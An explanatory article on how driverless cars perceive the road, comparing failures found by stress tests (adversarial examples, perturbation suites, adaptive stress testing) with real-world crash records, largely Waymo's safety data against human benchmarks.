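# Do failures found in tests of driverless-car perception match failures on the road?

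## How driverless cars perceive, and how their failures are tested and recorded

A driverless car is a road vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes by computer, with no person supervising. To do so, it must continually track where the lane goes and what is nearby. Perception is the part of the system that does this, using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses). It produces a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a speed. Most perception software now consists of machine-learning models, which engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand. The failures of such models are hard to predict from their code.

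Researchers provoke perception failures on purpose with doctored images, artificial fog and rare scenes, while regulators collect reports of crashes on real roads. The two groups may not be looking at the same failures. If the failures match, tests can reveal dangers before anyone gets hurt, but if they don't, a car could pass every test and still crash for a reason the tests didn't cover.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

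Driverless cars use several kinds of sensor, and each captures something different. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes three of them in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). According to Waymo, lidar gives three-dimensional shape, cameras capture what depends on colour and writing (traffic lights, street signs), and radar measures velocity and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. Not every developer uses all three. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who test driverless systems and found lidar in 95% of the systems, cameras in 93% and radar in about half.

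Detection comes next. A model marks a patch of the image, or a cluster of laser points, as an object. Classification labels the object "pedestrian". Tracking then links her to the detections in earlier frames, so the system treats them as one person and can calculate her speed and direction. Perception ends there, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the rest of the classical pipeline. A prediction module forecasts where she and other road users will be over the next several seconds, a planning module computes a safe and comfortable path for the car, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. If all of this works, the forecast puts her in the car's lane and the car stops before reaching her.

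Machine learning is most common in perception, the first stage of this chain, and less common in planning and control. Liao and colleagues found deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in about 95% of the perception modules that their respondents tested. In planning, deep learning and other machine learning each accounted for roughly 40%, and some teams used hand-written rules. Most respondents who worked on control named classical algorithms that predate neural networks. The respondents were recruited through personal contacts and GitHub addresses, and more than half worked at research institutes, so these shares are only a rough guide to what companies use on the road.

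An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building such systems, and reports Waymo's position that pure versions do not meet its safety bar. But Waymo has itself published a model that maps raw camera data directly to planned paths, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out. The system in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines the two approaches: engineers can train it as one piece, but it still outputs explicit objects along the way, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Most systems called "end-to-end" keep some internal structure, which is roughly why *Planning-Oriented End-to-End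 Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded.

A car's design affects how investigators can trace a failure. In a modular car, investigators with the logs can check whether the object list contained the pedestrian, but a pure end-to-end model may produce no such list. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. They scored its errors as deviations in steering because it produced no detections to count.

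### How perception goes wrong

The simplest error is a missed object, or false negative, such as when the woman is in the road but missing from the car's list of objects. The danger depends on how long the error lasts. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. At about 50 km/h, a car that detects her at 40 metres can brake at a moderate 2.4 m/s², while one that first detects her at 15 metres needs 6.4 m/s², an emergency stop. With a false object, or phantom, the car lists a pedestrian where there is only a shadow and brakes unnecessarily. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores phantoms by the speed the car loses and missed objects by the peak braking they would demand. On two public collections of recorded driving, between 65% and 93% of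 errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. Those thresholds are a choice, but the result suggests that a raw count of perception errors greatly overstates the number of dangerous ones.

When the system misclassifies an object, the object stays on the list under the wrong label. This can be harmful because the system relies on the label to predict what the object will do. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives the example of a system confusing a pedestrian with a stationary object. The system would then have no basis for predicting that the pedestrian will walk.

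Perception can also get an object's position or speed wrong. If a camera slips by five degrees on its mount, an object 40 metres away appears 3.5 metres to one side, about the width of a traffic lane. That error can make the planner treat a pedestrian in the road as if they were on the pavement. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) simulates angular errors of 5 to 25 degrees and perception delays of about 0.29 and 0.58 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about eight metres during the longer delay.

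Trackers bridge short gaps in detection, so a single missed frame usually does no harm, but a run of misses can make the tracker lose an object. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and the tracker drops that vehicle after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash. At, say, ten frames a second, the 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. The same number scattered over a minute would affect an average score equally but would probably do no harm. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw a related problem on a real car: parked vehicles briefly vanished from the detections and came back a few frames later. They suspect that this flicker kept the planner from settling on a path.

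Researchers do not all sort errors the same way. Nascimento and colleagues count class confusion as a kind of phantom, and treat a blind region, where a whole sector of the view goes missing, as separate from a missed object. Adding up counts from different studies therefore takes some care.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

Another distinction matters for crash data, between cars that drive themselves and cars that help a person drive. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the stated set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day that engineers designed it for. Here, a "driver-assistance system" means one that steers and controls speed while a human must supervise throughout. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, although "FSD" once stood for "Full Self-Driving".

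NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving using levels defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, classes Level 2 as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS). At Level 3, the human must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for, and Level 5 has no such limits. The order counts a prototype as an ADS even with a safety operator on board, so an "ADS crash" can happen with someone in the driver's seat.

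People often mix crash data for driver-assistance systems with data for automated driving systems (ADS), and companies have done so too. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes labelled one type of system as the other, and the agency is still working with them on corrections. The totals can't be compared directly because the two groups have different reporting thresholds. A more serious problem with pooling the data is that a driver-assistance crash can reflect human failure as well as system failure. When the system misses a pedestrian and the car hits her, the supervising driver has also failed to step in.

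### Kinds of test, and what an audit is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, using optimisation, to make a model get it wrong. For example, a program might adjust the pattern of a few stickers on a stop sign over many trials until the detector no longer finds the sign, although any passer-by can still read it.

A perturbation is any controlled change to sensor data made for a test, whether or not anyone has optimised it. Fog is the standard example. Lambertenghi and colleagues imitate its effect on lidar by deleting laser points at random, with more deletions further away. A point at distance *d* survives with probability e^(−α*d*), where α sets how thick the fog is. If α is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at ten metres survive, but only 45% of those on the woman at 40 metres. Their study covers 72 perturbations, including snow, sun glare, sensor noise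 and missing lidar beams.

A corner case is a rare or unusual scene that the training data covers poorly, such as an unfamiliar animal in the road. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define it formally as an observation *x* with label *y* whose probability under the training data is close to zero, *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0. Fog is therefore a corner case for a model trained only in clear weather, but stops being one once foggy images are added to the training set. A child who runs out from behind a parked car may not be a corner case, because that scene, though dangerous, is well known. The definition works well for developers, but someone who reads a crash report without access to the maker's training data cannot tell whether the scene was a corner case for that car.

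Besides their input, tests differ in whether the system's output controls a car. A model-level test scores the perception model on recorded data, with no car responding. For instance, the tester takes a few hundred stored frames of our pedestrian, adds fog, and counts how many still yield a detection. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) likens this to unit testing in ordinary software, where programmers check one component by itself. In a closed-loop test, the system's output moves a simulated or real car, and the movement changes what the sensors pick up next. If the system detects the woman late, the car brakes late, and she is closer in the next frame. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, using the terms offline and online testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a closed-loop test with a real Volkswagen,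 feeding altered sensor data into its software while it drove down a public street at 20 km/h. Waymo uses "closed-loop" more strictly, requiring the surrounding traffic to react as well. It compares replayed data to stepping into a video in which the other cars don't respond to what you do.

In an audit, an outsider checks whether the evidence supports the safety claim. The auditor may not run new tests, but examines how the company tested, what it recorded and whether its conclusion follows. In 2025 the German certification firm TÜV SÜD audited two Waymo programmes, one for remote assistance to its cars and one for its safety case, the structured argument that the cars are acceptably safe. CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings not* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the review took several months and measured each programme against industry standards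 and best practice. Waymo (2025) says the audit verified methods and processes, which is different from finding how often the cars crash. Waymo's automated "Critic", which grades its driving software, is not an audit because Waymo built both.

### Two lists of failures

Testers have provoked failures involving the sticker on the stop sign, the fogged lidar and the flickering parked car. These might overlap a great deal, or hardly at all, with the perception failures that investigators and companies have found after crashes.

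The main reason to expect test failures to differ from road failures is that testers choose the inputs a car receives, which they cannot do in ordinary driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues began each on-road trial at the highest severity and reduced it only if the car failed. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it does not show how often such conditions occur. That requires data on exposure, meaning how much driving took place in given conditions. Crash reports do not provide these data either, because NHTSA does not require companies to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

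The systems differ too, since academic testers mostly work with open or purpose-built software, whereas the crashes involve commercial systems that few outsiders can inspect. Crash reports also omit errors that the car recovers from. A mismatch can be a good sign, because a failure that developers find in testing and repair should never turn up in a crash. If a test programme worked perfectly, the failures found in tests and those found in crashes would not overlap at all.

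People who disagree about the safety of driverless cars often disagree about which evidence should matter most. Academic researchers in software engineering and machine learning tend to favour stress tests, reasoning that it is better to find a failure before it hurts someone. They usually use simulation. In a survey by Liao and colleagues, 62% of academics used simulation platforms, while 53% of industry practitioners concentrated on real-world testing.

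A second view is that driverless cars should be judged by their crash record relative to the miles they have driven. Companies with large driverless fleets tend to hold this view. Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million driverless miles, writes that there is "no substitute" for them, though it also simulates tens of billions of miles and maintains a safety case, as the TÜV SÜD audit shows.

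The third view is that safety should be shown through a structured argument that ties tests, driving data and engineering analysis to a definite claim, and that an outsider can audit. Safety engineers tend to hold this view, and it has gained support among rule-makers. According to meeting notes at GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the United Nations forum on vehicle rules in March 2026 that its draft regulations on automated driving rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and reporting from cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

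## The case for stress testing

The main argument for stress testing is that dangerous events are too rare to wait for. Suppose a perception failure causes a crash once in every 100 million miles on average. A fleet that drives 50 million miles then has a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of having no such crash, and its record would look clean despite the fault. If a crash does happen, the first evidence of the fault may be an injured pedestrian. Software updates add to the problem because miles driven with last year's model are weaker evidence about this year's. Testers can find the failure without hurting anyone by provoking it in a simulator or on stored data.

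Standard test data have the same gap, because they consist mostly of routine driving. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited hazards such as a collapsed road surface into real scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. They tested seven models that plan a car's path on 3,181 edited scenes. The planned path entered the hazard zone in 78% to 92% of the scenes, depending on the model. Adding the hazard shifted the path by only about one to two metres on average, so the models barely reacted. These are research models, and no car was moving, so a model had no chance to correct its path a moment later. Still, good scores on routine scenes did not guarantee a sensible response to these hazards.

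### Levels of corner case

Researchers sort corner cases by what is unusual about them. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) uses three broad layers: the sensor, the content of the scene, and events over time. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) divides these more finely and orders the levels by how hard they are for software to detect, starting with single pixels.

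| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The signal itself | Dead pixels, an overexposed image |
| Domain | The look of the whole scene | Fog, night, an unfamiliar city |
| Object | A thing missing from the training data | An unfamiliar animal |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A tree lying across the lane |
| Scenario (behaviour) | How events unfold over time | A driver who runs a red light |

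*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) sets out the same levels for lidar, with a laser fault in place of a camera's dead pixel.

A tester can use the levels as a checklist, because each method covers only some of them. Artificial fog and noise cover the sensor and domain levels, while edited hazards like those in *ExceptionDrive* cover objects and scenes. Testing behaviour requires a sequence of frames, and usually a simulated car that can respond.

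The weakness of such lists is that the people who write them tend to include what they themselves find difficult. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW's and Daimler's Level 3 systems operate only in traffic jams. This is partly why Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases by what the training data lack.

### Adversarial optimisation

Instead of working through a list, a tester can let an optimiser look for the input that the model handles worst. The problem it solves is:

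maximise *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original input, such as a camera image, and *y* is the correct answer. *f*θ is the model, with learned weights θ. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size the tester allows. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small, while an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts δ to make the loss large. The limit ε keeps the test fair because a person looking at an image with a small enough change would still answer *y*, so the mistake is the model's.

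A physical pattern is harder to design than a digital one because the tester can change only the object's surface, which the camera sees from many distances and angles and in different light. A pattern that works in one frame may do nothing in the next, so the optimiser maximises the average loss over many views. It also uses only colours that a printer can reproduce. Printing and distance usually remove fine detail, so physical patterns tend to be much easier to see than digital ones.

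Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried several attacks on OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, which uses a model to estimate the distance to the vehicle in front. They altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed this vehicle and measured how much the estimate changed. When the vehicle was within 20 metres, random noise changed the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, while the strongest optimised attack changed it by 34.45 metres, enough to make a vehicle 15 metres ahead seem almost 50 metres away. Beyond 20 metres, the same attack caused errors of about 8 metres, probably because a distant vehicle fills less of the image.

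These averages are signed, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out, which may make random noise look less harmful than it is. The test was also run on the model alone, using digitally altered frames. (Other studies test attacks on commercial cars.) But the gap between 0.30 and 34.45 metres is wide enough to show why researchers use optimisation, since a tester who tried only random noise would have concluded that the distance estimate was reliable.

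In a second experiment, on stop signs, Chen and colleagues ran the attacks against YOLOv8, a widely used open detector. This time random noise did more damage than the attack that had harmed OpenPilot most. The detector found 63% of the signs under noise and 89% under that attack. An optimiser can miss the worst input, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

The case for stress testing also depends on developers being able to repair the faults they find. The usual repair is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates worst-case inputs and trains the model on them. Formally, training picks the θ that minimises the maximum loss above, averaged over the training data. When Chen and colleagues trained OpenPilot's model on a mixture of attacks, the 34.45-metre error fell to 5.84 metres. But when they added random noise, the retrained model underestimated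 the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres away by 43 metres on average. A car with that fault might brake hard for distant traffic.

Other repairs also had drawbacks. Training the stop-sign detector on one kind of attack cut its score against a different kind from 73% to 41%. Cleaning each image with a generative model reduced the distance error to 4.98 metres but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. So a repaired model needs to be tested again, including in conditions it used to handle well.

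### Perturbation suites

A perturbation suite applies the same fixed list of disturbances to every model, which makes models easier to compare than attacks do, since an attack is tailored to one model. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), an early suite for driving, has 15 types of image corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, each at five levels of severity. Developers may not train on the corruptions, because the suite is meant to measure how well a model performs in conditions it was not trained on.

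Later suites added lidar. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes 27 degradations that researchers applied to three public driving datasets to produce the test sets KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Another suite, Robo3D, covers bad weather, outside disturbances and sensor failures, according to *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The tests in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) include fewer lidar beams, a narrower lidar view and missing cameras.

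Researchers usually score a detector by the share of its clean-weather performance that it keeps under stress. On nuScenes-C, the camera-and-lidar detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) kept at least 99.2% when its lidar lost points in various ways. Among types of weather, it compared least favorably with an earlier detector in snow, which *MambaFusion* attributes to snow degrading both sensors at once. That explanation seems right, and it matters for design because a second sensor is a good backup only against problems that don't also affect it.

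Stress-test suites take little effort because their weather is synthetic, while real bad weather is slow to collect. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses a dataset of real fog, with visibility between 20 and 100 metres, that took over 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe to gather. A suite's average also gives each condition a fixed weight, regardless of how common that condition is where the car will drive. Most suites run on stored data, although Lambertenghi and colleagues ran their 72 perturbations on a moving car.

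#### Cracked camera glass

Synthetic damage can differ from real damage, and a study of broken glass allows a direct comparison. In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2026) first filmed traffic through a windscreen with a coin-sized crack. The detector missed some vehicles and reported others that did not exist. In one frame, though, the crack raised the detector's confidence in a real car from 0.75 to 0.92, perhaps by giving the car a sharper edge.

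The researchers could not find enough photographs of broken glass to train or test on, so they built a simulator. It models the glass as a mesh of 10,000 points, applies a blow at a random place, and calculates how stress spreads through the mesh and where the glass cracks. It then renders how the cracks reflect light and blur the image. The researchers laid 10,000 simulated patterns, as well as patterns derived from 65 real photographs, over standard image collections. They scored only the objects behind a crack.

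On the BDD100K driving dataset, the average precision for pedestrians (a score that penalises both missed and false detections) was 66% with clear glass, 54% with real cracks and 26% with simulated ones. For cars, the corresponding scores were 80%, 70% and 57%. The simulated cracks lowered the pedestrian score by more than three times as many points as the real ones did. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that their simulated cracks are realistic because a statistical comparison found them close to the real patterns. The detection scores suggest that this kind of closeness is not enough, since two sets of images can be alike by a general measure and still affect a detector very differently.

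On another collection, KITTI, real cracks raised the pedestrian score from 26% to 70%, which the researchers connect to the sharper edges they saw on the road. It is hard to believe that broken glass makes a detector nearly three times better at finding people, and the low starting score may mean that something is wrong with the comparison. The study is stronger evidence that a cracked lens is a hazard worth testing for than it is for any particular figure.

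#### Hidden and vandalised stop signs

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, researchers at NIST, the American standards institute, combined natural and deliberate disturbances in one experiment. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's height and direction, with three settings for each, and combined these with four levels of obstruction, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstacles, including bushes, graffiti and an adversarial patch.

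Five detectors processed each approach to the sign. To pass, their average confidence in detecting it had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres. They passed in many scenarios. Of the weather settings, fog and low light impaired detection most, and obstructions delayed it further.

Ordinary obstructions sometimes reduced confidence more than vandalism did. In clear weather, when a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres. When the researchers instead altered the sign's colour, texture and contrast, also in clear weather, confidence was about 0.40 at the stopping distance, then rose and fell before settling at a high level at about 8 metres. With the altered sign in thick fog and a low sun, confidence at the stopping distance was 0.02.

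The researchers then drove a real car towards a real stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 10 mph, detection confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was ten metres away, and recovered just before the car reached its stopping distance of six metres. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. A human was driving, so the detectors' output did not affect whether the car stopped.

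These findings have limitations. The detectors were trained on general photographs rather than driving data, so a commercial system may well do better. The simulator's weather is simplified and its cameras produce no motion blur. The ambulance example is partly explained by poor visibility, since a human driver might also miss a half-hidden sign. The test was too easy in one respect, because the researchers calculated that stopping on wet asphalt takes about 51 metres but used the dry-road distance even in heavy rain.

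### Adaptive stress testing

A suite contains whatever its designers thought of, and an adversarial attack ignores how probable its input is. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to fail. Engineers first used it on collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the objective as:

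maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*

Each *s* is the state of the simulation at one time step, and each *a* is a disturbance, such as a noisy measurement or a pedestrian's sudden movement. *E* is the set of states that count as failures, and *P* is the probability of the whole sequence.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes this program as an adversary to the system under test. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance *a* and receives a reward of log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the probability of that disturbance. The reward is close to zero for a likely disturbance and very negative for an unlikely one. If a run ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities,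 so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most likely one that ends in failure.

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to lidar perception in bad weather. Its first example was a single turning vehicle, with a 10% chance of losing each laser point that hit it. Under this model, each extra lost point makes the disturbance nine times less likely, so the search favours removing as few points as possible. It found that removing 15 points at one time step made the detector almost reverse its estimate of the vehicle's heading, and the system then predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. A conventional adversarial method removed 112 points, spread over every time step, and made the vehicle disappear from the detector's output.

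The main experiment used 123 real clear-weather scenes from nuScenes and added rain to the laser data with a physics-based model. The system failed if it lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than two metres from its true position, or predicted its path with an error above 15 metres. In heavy rain of 20 to 40 mm per hour, the search found a failure in 51% of the scenes, compared with 25% for random sampling with the same number of tries. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. In one scene, a car was pulling straight ahead at a traffic light, but the simulated rain made it appear to turn across the test car's path, which could have caused needless hard braking.

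The 51% figure is the share of scenes in which a search of up to 2,000 tries found at least one pattern of raindrops that caused a failure, not the chance of failing in heavy rain. The detector, tracker and prediction model were research software from before 2022. The study did show that a guided search finds more failures than a random one, without relying on unrealistic disturbances.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to return crashes that no driver could have avoided and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures. The estimates of likelihood also depend on the accuracy of the model used to produce them. If the rain model is wrong about how drops scatter laser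 light, the "most likely" failure may be very unlikely outdoors.

Some simulated searches lead to failures on a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a related technique to choose tests for a car on a track. In one test, the car crashed after its software, Apollo 3.5, failed to detect a pedestrian for at least a second. More often, the fault was in planning, with the software switching back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

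### Contrived inputs and natural failures

Critics of adversarial testing object that hardly anyone attacks cars this way. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can pull it down or cover it with a bag, without using an optimiser. The test inputs can also be contrived. Delecki and colleagues judged that the disturbances from their conventional adversarial method were unlikely to occur in the real world. If so, the failures may interest security researchers but have little to do with ordinary crashes.

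Defenders of the method reply that an optimiser finds weaknesses that already exist, and that weather or wear could trigger them too. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) offer the best theoretical support in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Working with image classifiers, they argue that errors under attack and errors under random noise are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon".

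A simple geometric argument suggests that if random noise occasionally makes a classifier mislabel an image, a much smaller optimised change will too. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value pushes a certain image across the boundary 1% of the time. The boundary must then be 2.33σ away. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so the total length of the noise is around 388σ, but almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary. A change optimised to go straight towards the boundary can cross it with less than a hundredth of that length.

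But the argument is much weaker in the direction that matters for road safety, from errors under attack to errors under random noise. If the boundary were 10σ away, an optimiser could still cause the error with a small change, while random noise would practically never cause it. The OpenPilot result looks like this case, with a huge error under attack and almost none under noise.

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents 7,934 unaltered photographs that leading detectors misclassified with high confidence. These photographs don't show that an optimiser would have found the same weaknesses. If it would, models that resist artificial changes should also cope better with natural ones, and mostly they do not. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), eight correlations between the two kinds of robustness ranged from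 −0.26 to 0.61. The two highest were between robustness to image corruptions, of the kind found in perturbation suites, and robustness to natural changes between video frames.

Training a model to resist attacks can make it worse at handling natural changes. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained classifiers and found that they did worse than ordinary ones when objects appeared against unfamiliar backgrounds or from unusual angles. The paper's explanation is that these models rely more on incidental clues, such as the background. The effect did not appear with noise or blur, which leave those clues in place. *COCO-O* (2023) reports a similar weakness in object detectors built to resist attacks, though another detector that used adversarial images differently in training improved on natural changes.

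The case for stress testing is stronger when the search is limited to changes that also occur naturally. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes a program that learned what natural damage to traffic signs looks like, then searched within that range for damage that would fool a classifier. Training on the results made a model better at recognising signs with real damage. For road safety, then, it is more useful to test plausible rain or wear than arbitrary pixel patterns, even though the arbitrary patterns produce more spectacular errors.

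## The case for the crash record

On public roads, nobody has to choose the hazards or decide how much weight each one gets, as testers do in a stress test. A fleet that drives enough miles encounters fog, glare, worn signs and children behind parked cars about as often as they occur where it drives, along with hazards that no tester thought of. The crash record also reflects how the complete car performs, so if a detector loses a pedestrian for three frames, the record shows only whether the car hit her.

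People who cross the street in front of these cars want to know how likely they are to get hurt. They can judge that from injuries per mile, but not from a detector's score on foggy images. Counting injuries also requires no theory about which perception errors are dangerous.

### Comparing a crash rate with a human benchmark

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. It means little without a comparison, usually with the rate for human drivers. Waymo publishes such a comparison on a web page that it updates as new crash reports come in. Making the two rates comparable is harder than calculating them.

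Location has a large effect on crash rates, because crowded streets produce more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Waymo therefore takes human crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each area by the share of Waymo's driving done there. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet's rate were 3, it would look worse than human drivers on the first figure and better on the second. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the method cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

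A fair comparison must also count the same kinds of crash for driverless cars and human drivers. Driverless-car companies have to report contacts so slight that few people would call the police about them. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions (leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo's main comparisons therefore use outcomes that both kinds of data record fairly well: any injury, a deployed airbag, and a serious injury or death.

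A driverless fleet's crash rate is based on how many of its vehicles crash, so the fair benchmark is the national rate of crashed vehicles, not of crashes. In 2022, vehicles in America travelled 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

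Human drivers do not report every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo's cars would still have a lower rate of injury crashes without this correction. If the correction means dividing the reported rate by 0.68, removing it would reduce Waymo's current advantage from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

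Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, because police data do not count vehicles that nothing touched. This choice works in Waymo's favour. If a Waymo car brakes for an object that isn't there and two other vehicles collide while avoiding the Waymo, that crash is missing from the comparison, although the company may still have to report it to NHTSA.

The last step is to calculate a confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. Waymo assumes that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The interval's width depends almost entirely on the fleet's crashes, because the human benchmark includes so many. Waymo calculates that once the benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding more human miles barely narrows the interval.

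### Waymo's results

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo researchers, applied these methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and sorts crashes into eleven types. The rate of serious-injury crashes was 85% below the human benchmark. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% lower. No crash type was significantly more common than with human drivers.

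The same methods now cover almost five times as much driving. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. The next table compares the number of injury crashes Waymo had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, whoever was at fault.

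| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (follows an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
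| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

The published percentages imply three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small count, by the Poisson method the true average could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, which is a very large improvement even at the lower end.

The pedestrian row is the most relevant to perception. Waymo's cars had seven such crashes instead of 93, which would be hard to explain if they often failed to see people in the road. Front-to-rear crashes are less reassuring, because they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human total. Many may simply be other drivers running into the back of a Waymo, which its software can do little about, but braking for an object that isn't there would also tend to cause such crashes. The published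 totals do not separate the two.

The difference in Waymo's reported advantage between San Francisco (90%) and Los Angeles (65%) comes mostly from the benchmarks, which are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo's own injury rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, its San Francisco cars would show an advantage of 73%.

### Independent and insurance data

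Waymo wrote the comparison itself, but it publishes the mileage and crash identifiers, so outsiders can check the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crash reports from 2021 to 2024.

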